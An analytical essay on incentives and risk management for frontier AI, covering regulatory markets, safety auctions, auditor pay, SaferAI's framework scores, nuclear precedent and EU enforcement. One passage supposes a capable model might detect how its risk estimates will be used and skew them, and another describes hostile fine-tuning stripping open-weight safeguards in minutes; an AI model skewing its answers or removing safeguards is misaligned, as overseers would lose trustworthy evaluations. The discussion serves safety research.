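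In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outside observers think Anthropic broke its word. Some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything. Others asked why any company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep.

The payoffs in Bova's race support part of Anthropic's case, because a company that is careful alone gets nothing. They also show why a conditional promise could work. If each company binds itself to be safe as long as the other is, neither can get the 0.6 from being the only one to skip safety. They each get 0.5 if both are safe and 0.3 if neither is. But a company can keep such a promise only if it can check what its rival is doing. Anthropic's critics also have a point, because a company that has dropped one promise under competitive pressure will find it harder to persuade rivals that it would keep another.

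### Paying private regulators

Someone independent could do the checking. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield propose a regulatory market, in which the government sets safety targets and licenses private regulators, and every AI company must hire one of them. Competition between the regulators is meant to produce better and cheaper ways to test AI systems. Bova and colleagues use their model to study how the government should pay the regulators.

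A private regulator can test companies carefully, which costs it 1 unit more and catches 60% of unsafe ones, or laxly, which catches none. It forces any company it catches to slow down to half the safe speed. By the model's formulas, a company that skips safety under a careful regulator has an expected payoff of 0.44 against a safe rival, compared with 0.50 if it were safe. Against an unsafe rival, the payoffs are 0.19 for skipping safety and 0.40 for being safe. Careful testing therefore makes safety the better choice whatever the rival does.

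The government can't tell directly which regulators are careful, so paying all of them the same amount gives none of them a reason to test well. Bova and colleagues compare two other ways to pay. A bounty rewards a regulator for each unsafe company it catches. "Vigilant" pay goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back if it discovers that the regulator missed a violation. With a payment of 1.2 units, a regulator's net gain is:

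| How companies behave | Bounty: careful | Bounty: lax | Vigilant pay: careful | Vigilant pay: lax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a careful regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most, because companies in the model see how carefully a regulator works before they decide how to behave. If the regulator is careful, they comply, so it has no violations to catch and earns nothing, however large the bounty. Vigilant pay rewards a careful regulator for the violations it prevented, while a lax one loses payment for those it missed.

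Bova and colleagues then simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that try out strategies and copy whoever is doing well. With bounties, regulators in the dilemma zone became lax and companies stayed unsafe, as if there were no regulatory market. With vigilant pay, many regulators became careful and unsafe behaviour fell. Some unsafe behaviour remained because, once companies are always safe, a lax regulator earns 1.2 and a careful one only 0.2. Regulators then become lax, and companies can start taking risks again.

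Bova and colleagues also compare the regulatory market with a government that does all the testing equally well. Government testing completely removes unsafe behaviour from the dilemma zone. But it also slows companies down where the risk is low enough that society would prefer speed, whereas private regulators mostly stop investing there. Bova and colleagues count this as a large advantage of regulatory markets, but they find that overregulation is no longer an important concern once the harm to outsiders reaches about a fifth of the benefit of getting the technology sooner. The advantage may therefore be small for models that could cause a catastrophe.

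Paying regulators to be vigilant also depends on the government finding out what they missed. In the model, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of careful testing, which is 1. If the government had only a 50% chance of catching a lax regulator, that regulator would keep half its pay on average, and the payment would have to exceed 2. At 10%, it would have to exceed 10. A government that could catch most missed violations would already have much of the expertise it wanted to pay regulators for.

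Bova and colleagues expect companies to pay more to regulators they think will judge them favourably, and they warn of collusion. The simulation assumes that developers imitate their peers, but they note that large developers may plan ahead instead. Slowing down a company also has no effect on weights it has already published.

### An auction for safety

Private regulators can make companies meet a standard, but give them no reason to exceed it. Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, propose a contest that does. It works as follows:

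1. The regulator sets a minimum safety score and announces a bonus, such as a tax credit or faster approval of a release.
2. Each company decides how much to spend on making its model safer, and submits the model.
3. The regulator tests the models and bans the release of any that score below the minimum.
4. It pairs the remaining models at random, and the safer model in each pair wins the bonus. Both may go on the market.

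Economists call this an all-pay auction, because the losers don't get their money back. A company's "bid" is what it spends on safety. Without the bonus, every company that takes part spends exactly enough to pass, since any further spending brings it nothing. With the bonus, its best bid is

b = p + v × F(v) − ∫₀^v F(z) dz

where p is the cost of reaching the minimum score, v is what the bonus is worth to the company, and F(v) is the chance that a randomly chosen rival values the bonus less. Since companies that value the bonus more also bid more, F(v) is the chance of winning. The bid is an equilibrium, meaning that no company can do better by changing its own bid while the others keep to the formula.

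Suppose that passing costs $50 million, the right to release is worth $60 million to a company, and the bonus is worth $20 million to it. In the simplest case that Bornstein and colleagues solve, where companies' values are spread evenly up to $100 million, this company has a 55% chance of winning. Its best bid is

$50 million + (0.55 × $20 million) − $5.5 million ≈ $55.5 million

The company spends $5.5 million more on safety than the rules require, but its expected profit still rises from $10 million to $15.5 million because the bonus is worth $11 million to it on average. If the release were worth only $48 million to a company, it would lose $2 million without the bonus and stay out of the market. With the bonus, it expects to gain $3.5 million, so it enters.

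Bornstein and colleagues report that the auction raises spending on safety by up to 20% and participation by up to 15%, compared with a minimum standard alone. They calculated these figures from their own equations, which describe ideal companies that follow the formula. Their one experiment with real AI models tested the auction's assumption that better compliance costs more. They trained image classifiers on faces with increasing shares of data from under-represented groups. As the share rose from 5% to 50%, a measure of unequal error rates between groups fell from 22.6 to 9.4. This supports the assumption for one kind of fairness, where developers know what to spend money on. It is little evidence that the assumption holds for preventing an engineered epidemic, where spending more may not improve safety.

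The comparison with a minimum standard also makes the auction look better than it is, because only the auction pays companies. The regulator could spend about the same amount by giving $10 million to every company that passes the standard. In the example, this would attract more companies than the auction does, since the grant is worth more to each of them than the $5.5 million they gain on average from competing. The auction's advantage over such a grant is that it leads companies to spend more on safety.

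That contribution could disappear if companies colluded. Suppose two companies like the one in the example agree to spend only the minimum, and the regulator splits the bonus between models that tie. Each then earns $60 million + $10 million − $50 million = $20 million, more than the $15.5 million it would earn by competing. With only a few leading developers, such an agreement would not be hard to reach. The auction also requires a single score for how safe a model is. If the score came from public tests, developers would compete to do well on those tests, which may not make their models any less dangerous.

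Random pairing is a smaller weakness and is easy to fix. The two safest models might be paired with each other, so one would get no bonus while a much less safe model wins one in another pair. Bornstein and colleagues suggest repeating the draw many times, or paying each company according to its rank, so that the company in the middle would get half the bonus.

### Releasing a model that nobody uses

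The auction assumes that the regulator sets its rules first and developers respond, but a release can also lead the regulator to change the rules. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) simulates markets in which people use AI models to bargain, trade and persuade on their behalf. Its data come from an existing collection of 80,100 simulated games between 13 language models.

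In each simulated market, two people, Alice and Bob, each choose a model to represent them. A regulator sets the rules, such as how much each side knows, whether the models may exchange free-form messages and how many rounds they have. It aims for the fairest outcome, or in other runs the most efficient one, given the models that Alice and Bob would choose.

In the main example, four models are available, and under the fairest rules Alice earns 0.49 and Bob 0.50. Alice then releases a fifth model. If the rules stayed the same, she would use it, and the fairness score would drop from 1.00 to 0.976. The regulator therefore switches to rules under which fairness is 0.990 and nobody has a reason to use the new model. This change raises Alice's earnings to 0.52 and lowers Bob's to 0.46, so Alice gains from releasing a model that nobody uses.

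Shapira and colleagues call this the "Poisoned Apple" effect. They compared the market before and after a release more than 50,000 times. Many releases helped one side and hurt the other, and in some settings, nobody went on to use the released model in about three in ten of those cases. After 43% to 53% of releases, the regulator's old rules were no longer the best.

Letting the regulator ban one model made the problem worse. In bargaining games with a regulator that wanted fairness, the effect accounted for 25.0% of the cases in which one side gained and the other lost. That share rose to 40.6% when the regulator could ban one model. Instead of banning the new model, the regulator may ban a different one and change the rules if that scores higher, so a release has more ways to shift the outcome. The effect declined only when the regulator could ban many models.

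The simulation doesn't show that any company has done this or would do it. It involves two users, a regulator with perfect information, and rules that govern bargaining rather than safety. Alice's release is also an interpretation of the data, since the developers of the 13 models weren't trying to influence these games. The finding is still relevant to policies that respond to rivals' releases. Under OpenAI's marginal-risk clause, for example, a competitor's poorly protected model could lead OpenAI to relax its safeguards before anyone had misused that model.

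### Who pays the auditor

Conditional promises, private regulators and safety auctions all need someone to inspect models honestly. Moreira Tomei and colleagues argue that publishing audit results gives companies a reason to improve, because investors, customers and regulators can see the results. Several audit arrangements of 2026 move in this direction.

Anthropic's policy provides for regular reports on its models' risks, which the company aims to have independent outsiders review. In September, according to the news agency ANI, the company also committed to embedded evaluators, outside testers who work within a developer, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. State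 measures on auditing include Illinois's SB 315 and California's registry of auditors.

A registry can keep out unqualified auditors, but developers may still look for the most lenient one on the list, which is another case of the unilateralist's curse. If each of five auditors has an independent 10% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, and a developer can try them in turn until one approves, the model has a 41% chance of passing. A rule that assigned auditors at random, or made developers disclose every audit they had commissioned, would prevent this.

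An auditor that depends on the developer for its fees has a reason to be lenient even without such shopping around. Suppose it makes $5 million a year in profit from a developer, and reporting a fault brings a 30% chance of losing a year's business. Reporting the fault then costs the auditor $1.5 million on average, so the expected penalty for overlooking it must be larger. If the government discovers one overlooked fault in ten, the penalty must exceed $15 million. Having the government or an industry-wide fund pay the auditor would remove the fear of losing the client, but by the logic of vigilant pay, the auditor would still need to face a loss for being careless.

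A bad finding must also have consequences for the developer. In Bova's race model, a company that skips safety gains 0.1 of the prize for winning the market if its rival is safe, and 0.3 if its rival is not. If auditors catch 60% of unsafe companies and a fine is the only consequence, the fine has to exceed 0.3/0.6, or half the prize. A voluntary accord can't impose a fine that large. Letting auditors delay a release until the developer fixes the problem could be just as effective, because the developer would lose the head start it gained by skipping safety.

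## What would make these methods shared practice

An auditor can hold a developer only to what the developer has promised, and most developers have promised little that can be measured. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies, which are policies describing how each company will find, judge and limit catastrophic risks from its models. SaferAI released the study in December 2025 and revised it in 2026.

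### How far company frameworks are from the methods

The researchers scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For risk modelling, 40% of the score depends on whether the company publishes a risk model for every danger it names. Another 40% depends mainly on how precisely the company describes its method, such as whether it uses event trees or fault trees to break a path to harm into measurable steps. The last 20% depends on review by independent outsiders.

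| Company | All 65 criteria | Risk modelling | Setting a limit on risk | Showing that safeguards keep risk within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 29% | 7% | 10% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 18% | 16% | 25% |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | 24% | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Meta | 21% | 41% | 22% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 13% | 4% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 7% | 25% |
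| xAI | 16% | 31% | 13% | 10% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 3% | 25% |
| Magic (US start-up) | 11% | 4% | 9% | 10% |
| Naver (South Korea) | 10% | 4% | 3% | 10% |
| Cohere (Canada) | 8% | 9% | 3% | 0% |
| Best mark on every criterion, combined | 54% | 49% | 23% | 50% |

Meta leads on risk modelling because it describes concrete scenarios, such as an AI model breaking into a fully patched corporate network without human help, and the abilities an AI would need for each. xAI sets out five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon. No company published a probability or severity for any of its risk models, or a limit that combined the two. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say what chance of it would be too high. SaferAI's example of a complete limit is a less than 1% chance of more than $500 million in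 damage in a year.

These marks cover published commitments, so a company with good private practice but a thin document scores badly. They also predate Anthropic's new policy of February 2026. The criteria come from an earlier proposal by SaferAI's own researchers, so a low mark partly means that a company doesn't follow SaferAI's approach. SaferAI also helped G42 write the framework that came third, as it discloses. It has published its reasons for all 780 marks so that others can dispute them.

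The bottom row of the table shows that a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 75% on risk governance, which includes risk officers, audits and board oversight, but only 49% on risk modelling and 23% on setting a limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) separates problems where the science is unsettled from those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and from those where people agree on what to do but don't do it. Seven of the twelve frameworks mention no internal audit of AI risks, although other industries know how to run one. By contrast, nobody yet has a settled way to put a defensible number on the limit, so urging companies to do better won't be enough there.

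### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear regulators took about twenty years to move from engineering judgement to numerical risk estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400), the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure. The study estimated the chance of a reactor core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Its summary for general readers compared the risk to the public from reactors with the risk from meteorites.

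In 1978, a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that the basic method was sound but that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties. The reviewers could not say whether the estimates were too high or too low. They also complained that the summary was easy to misuse in public debate. In January 1979, the commission announced that it no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable.

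Two months later, a reactor core at Three Mile Island partly melted. American commercial reactors had by then run for roughly 500 reactor-years, and the study's figure implied a 2.5% chance of such an event in that time. The accident fitted the reviewers' complaint that the study understated its uncertainty, though a single accident can't refute a probability. It also vindicated the study's conclusion that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a large pipe, on which regulators had concentrated. At Three Mile Island, a valve had stuck open, and operators who misread their instruments had cut back the emergency cooling.

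Official inquiries into the accident recommended wider use of probabilistic methods. In 1988, the commission asked every plant operator to look for weaknesses in its plant that could lead to a severe accident, and nearly all of them used a probabilistic assessment to do it. In 1995, the commission adopted a general policy of using such assessments as far as current methods and data allowed, alongside its older engineering rules. The method was thus adopted because it ranked dangers usefully, even though people still disputed its estimates of total risk.

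AI developers can't simply follow the same path. Jackson and colleagues point out that the classical method assumes engineers can list in advance how a system might fail, which they can't do for a general-purpose model whose workings are opaque and whose errors can look like good answers. AI developers also have to account for criminals, who adapt to improved defences in a way that failing equipment doesn't. And a reactor runs for decades with much the same design, while a leading AI model may be out of date in months, long before a twenty-year assessment programme could finish.

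The regulator was also in a different position, because the commission could refuse or withdraw a licence, so operators had to answer its questions. And people could learn from Three Mile Island with little harm done, because the containment building held and very little radiation escaped. Stelling and colleagues warn that some harms from AI could be irreversible or global, in which case there would be no such chance to learn from the first accident.

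### Common scenarios and units

Jackson and colleagues base their research agenda on a workshop with 22 experts. Most of the experts' questions concerned cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction and some forms of loss of control. Many of the questions arise because separate groups build risk models that nobody can compare. One group measures harm in dollars per year, another in deaths per incident, and each chooses its own attacker and baseline.

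Even official standards differ on what counts as a risk. Ziosi and colleagues note that ISO 31000, a general risk management standard, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which includes opportunities. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for safety standards, defines it by the probability and severity of harm. Under ISO 31000, a developer could list both a delayed product launch and an engineered epidemic as risks.

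A comparison exercise would show how much the choice of method matters. The organisers would publish one scenario for each danger, fixing the attacker, the victims, the period, the baseline and the evidence. They would ask for separate estimates of deaths, financial losses and the chance of exceeding a stated level of harm. Several teams would then build risk models without seeing one another's work. For cyber attacks, the teams could all use the attack steps listed in MITRE ATT&CK. According to Jackson and colleagues, no equivalent catalogue exists for biological weapons, manipulation or loss of control, so someone would have to write one first.

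Some teams should use SaferAI's scenarios and others should use Bayesian networks, the main rival approach. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, such as an AI model's hacking ability, the strength of a firm's defences and the success of an attack, with arrows from causes to effects. Each variable has a table of its probabilities given its direct causes. This handles steps that depend on one another, because a shared cause appears once and affects everything downstream. But the tables double in size with each added yes-or-no cause, so a yes-or-no variable with five such causes needs 32 probabilities and one with ten needs 1,024. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't show attackers and defenders reacting to each other.

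The teams' estimates could be useful even if they didn't agree on everything. Suppose one team estimates the annual harm at $5 million from trusted access, $60 million from public hosted access and $90 million from open weights, while another estimates $20 million, $300 million and $700 million. Both teams rank the options in the same order, which is enough for a developer that only wants to know which form of release is safest. A regulator with a limit of $100 million would need closer agreement, because the teams disagree about whether public hosted access and open weights exceed it. Weather forecasters combine models by giving more weight to those that have predicted well. AI risk models have no such record yet, so for now it would be more honest to publish the range of estimates than an average.

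### Panels that can be compared over time

Small tests of elicited estimates have found wide gaps between groups of experts, but nobody knows how large such gaps usually are. Researchers could find out by asking the same questions to several panels recruited separately by different organisations. The panels should include different kinds of people, because averaging their estimates does little to remove a mistake they all share.

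Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing specialists with superforecasters and with language models. Few specialists understand both a field such as virology and the practical use of AI. Superforecasters have done well on some kinds of questions, but it is unclear whether they can judge how an AI ability affects one technical step of an attack. The workshop's participants also wanted to know whether language models could make these judgments. The report ranks comparing different language models above comparing ways of prompting them.

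Using language models to estimate the danger of language models is also circular. A more capable model might detect how its answers will be used and skew them, and nobody would notice without outside evidence. Policymakers may distrust even answers that are as accurate as a person's.

The panels should answer again when something important changes, such as the release of a much stronger model or the discovery of a new type of attack. Workshop participants preferred this to a fixed calendar alone. Each round could include some questions about an older model on which no new evidence had appeared. If the estimates for the old model rose by 20% anyway, researchers would know that a 20% rise for the new one might mean nothing. Each round also needs some questions that an experiment will soon settle, because the panels could otherwise become consistent without becoming accurate.

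### How well safeguards work

Every comparison of release conditions depends on how much misuse the safeguards stop, and companies rarely commit to a figure. Stelling and colleagues checked companies' frameworks for measurable requirements, such as a rule that jailbreaks must succeed less than 1% of the time. No framework scored above 10% on this criterion.

Trusted access still needs a test with impostors. Outside testers would apply under false identities and, if they got in, try to get help that the rules forbid. The developer's reviewers would not know which applicants were testers. If 300 impostors applied independently and none got in, the developer could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such impostors would get in. If three got in, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 2.9%. But real impostors share what works, so the test would have to be repeated with testers who had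 learned from earlier successes.

Models with open weights need a different test because attackers can alter them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* sets out sixteen research problems, from choosing training data to tracking models after release. Several concern tamper resistance, meaning training that makes a model's safeguards hard to remove. Developers of these defences often report that they withstand thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning. When other teams attack them, the best defences typically withstand only several hundred training steps. Even thousands of steps may take an attacker a few minutes and cost tens of dollars.

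Evaluators could measure safeguards by how much money and time an attacker needs to get past them. Independent teams could try to restore a model's dangerous abilities on budgets of $100, $10,000 and $1 million, and report how much they recovered at each. They would have to try more than fine-tuning, since merging a model with another or compressing it can also weaken its safeguards. They should also give the model documents and a web browser. In one experiment, a model that had never learned about biological threats still answered questions about them when researchers gave it a textbook or a scientific paper. RAND found that most developers of open-weight models did none of the tests it recommends, so somebody else may have to pay for this work.

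Solving a few of the sixteen problems could add new forms of release. In a split deployment, part of the model runs on the user's computer and the rest on the developer's server, so the developer can monitor how people use the model and can still withdraw it. Attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part if it is small. Nobody has measured how quickly reconstruction gets harder as the developer hides more of the model, so developers can't know how much to hide. Releasing an encrypted model that needs the developer's help to run is further off. Current methods handle models with tens of millions of parameters, and gpt-oss-120b has more than a thousand times as many.

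### Counting incidents

Records of real harm could correct the experts' estimates, but existing records are poor. Jackson and colleagues report that public lists of software flaws usually don't record whether AI played a part, even when other sources confirm that it did, and that companies have more reason to publicise successes than failures. Attacks carried out without AI, which are the baseline for measuring uplift, are also becoming harder to find as criminals adopt AI for ordinary tasks. Researchers may soon be able to measure uplift only by recruiting people for experiments.

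A useful study would take a random sample of attacks and have two investigators judge separately what AI contributed to each. It could also estimate how many attacks go unrecorded by comparing two independent lists, a method that biologists use to count animals. If an insurer's records contain 200 incidents, a police database contains 150, and 30 appear in both, the estimated total is

200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000

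The two lists together contain 320 different incidents, so about two-thirds of all incidents would be missing from both. Serious incidents are probably more likely to reach both lists, which would make the true total higher still.

A Bayesian network can take in such data as it arrives. Suppose modellers think there is a 20% chance that a new AI model substantially helps ransomware groups. If it does, they expect a 60% chance of a clear rise in attacks within six months, and otherwise 20%. If the rise occurs, the chance that the model is helping becomes

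(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 43%

The rise more than doubles the estimate, but something else is still more likely than not to be to blame. Raising the estimate further would take evidence about which model the criminals used. For open weights, that depends on watermarks and other ways of recognising a model after people have modified it, which are also among the sixteen technical problems. Download counts don't help much, because knowing that people download gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month doesn't tell anyone what they do with it.

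Companies will not volunteer bad news if it leads to lawsuits. Workshop participants therefore wanted legal protection for good-faith reports and a neutral body to receive them, as NASA does for aviation through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs that system because airlines hesitated to tell their regulator about mistakes. The protection would have to be narrow, because developers would have less reason to be careful if they could escape liability for an incident by reporting it.

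### Measuring benefits and testing incentives

Most of this research concerns harm, but a release decision also needs an estimate of what people would lose if the developer held the model back. SaferAI grades whether a company that accepts more risk than other industries justifies doing so, for instance by comparing costs with benefits, and all twelve companies scored zero on this.

Defensive benefits are probably the easiest to measure, because a developer that can't admit everyone to a trusted-access programme at once could admit applicants in random order. Suppose 12% of open-source projects would repair their most serious known flaw within three months without access, and 24% with it. A trial would need about 210 projects in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference. It would also measure the rate at which defenders finish their work, which is needed to estimate the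 best defender-first window. A similar trial comparing hosted access with a private copy of the weights would show what open weights add.

Incentive mechanisms are the least tested of these methods, and the risk-management literature offers little help. Ziosi and colleagues, for example, exclude risk transfer, which usually means insurance, from their review because it does not itself reduce harm. A trial could begin to show whether insurance nonetheless leads developers to take more care. Insurers could offer randomly chosen clients a discount for adopting a particular safeguard, then measure how many adopt it and whether their smaller losses fall, since catastrophes are too rare for a trial to compare.

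Audits would be easier to test. Researchers could plant known faults in AI models and assign the models at random to auditors under different pay rules. If auditors paid by the developer report 60% of the faults and auditors paid from a common fund report 80%, about 105 planted faults under each rule would give a 90% chance of detecting the gap. The same trial could also test the vigilant pay that did well in simulations. Developers would have to cooperate or be compelled by law, and auditors who knew about the trial might behave better than usual during it.

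### How research could become an obligation

Companies are most likely to adopt these methods if a rule refers to them. The European Union already has such a rule. The EU AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code calls for risk modelling and risk estimation with "state of the art" methods. But as Jackson and colleagues observe, it doesn't define the term, and there is no consensus on what it means.

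The undefined phrase could raise the standard or lower it. If one developer publishes a good risk model and an independent group confirms that it is useful, other developers will struggle to argue that the work is impossible or premature. If nobody publishes one, every developer can claim that its brief qualitative account is as good as anyone's. Developers would then share a reason to keep the standard low, much as they do when courts judge carelessness by what the industry normally does. SaferAI's scores for risk modelling show how much room there is for argument. Combining every practice that at least one company already promises would earn 49%, while the typical company scores about 14%.

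Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to restrict or withdraw one. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation when a large developer breaks its own published framework. Fining developers for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to write ones too vague to break. The Code partly avoids this problem by specifying what a framework must contain.

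The Commission could use these powers to settle what the Code leaves open, for example by publishing reference scenarios and explaining why it accepted one developer's risk model and rejected another's. It would need people able to judge the risk models. Existing standards for managing AI risk are of limited help because they were written mostly with narrower systems in mind.

Some of the workshop's participants wanted developers to build the first risk model for their own systems and independent evaluators to challenge it with their own information. The participants agreed that no organisation should both advise a developer and audit it, a rule that would be hard to reconcile with SaferAI's work on G42's framework. They also considered a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews many independent models and reports where they agree. That panel works by consensus,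 which has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer cautious estimates. AI companies and their governments would have similar reasons to press for low figures.

Publishing everything would make checking easier but could also give attackers a plan. Participants favoured several levels of disclosure, with the broad conclusions shared widely and the detailed scenarios, numbers and structure reserved for trusted technical bodies. Outsiders who saw only the conclusions would then have to trust the people who had seen the rest.

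### The objection from false precision

Critics can fairly object that numbers would make release decisions look more rigorous without changing them. A developer that has already decided to release a model needs only a risk estimate below its limit, and a quantitative model offers many places to find one. Suppose an honest estimate is $200 million a year, the product of six uncertain quantities. Lowering each by 25%, well within the range over which experts disagree, gives

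$200 million × 0.75⁶ = $36 million

If the limit is $50 million, the release now passes. None of the changes looks dishonest on its own, and a reader who sees only the result can't tell that anyone made them.

Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants doubted whether complex risk models were justified with such poor data, because fine detail can give a false sense of accuracy. More detail also means more possible correlations. A risk model with five quantities has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten quantities has 45. Most modellers assume that all the quantities are independent. The nuclear precedent also supports these doubts, since people misused the 1975 study's confidently worded summary, with its reassuring comparisons.

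Defenders of quantification reply that a developer that releases a model without an estimate has still judged the risk acceptable, but has kept that judgement hidden. Outsiders can check a developer's conduct against a stated number. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, the company released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded them, and the final framework of August 2025 left the thresholds out. Outsiders could notice this only because the draft had set specific thresholds rather than promising to watch for "meaningful" risk.

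That reply is good only for numbers that come before the decision, and the critics' case is strongest when a developer publishes a single low figure afterward without its assumptions. A developer can make its estimate harder to skew by fixing the limit, the scenarios and the structure of the risk model before it tests the AI model, and by letting an independent team rerun the calculation with its own inputs. It can also report which changes would reverse the result. In the example, a 21% reduction in each quantity is enough to bring $200 million under the limit, and a board or regulator that knew this would not treat $36 million as a finding. The standard also depends on the use. A rough estimate may be enough for choosing which safeguard to improve first, but a claim that a release is safe should rest on the high end of the range.
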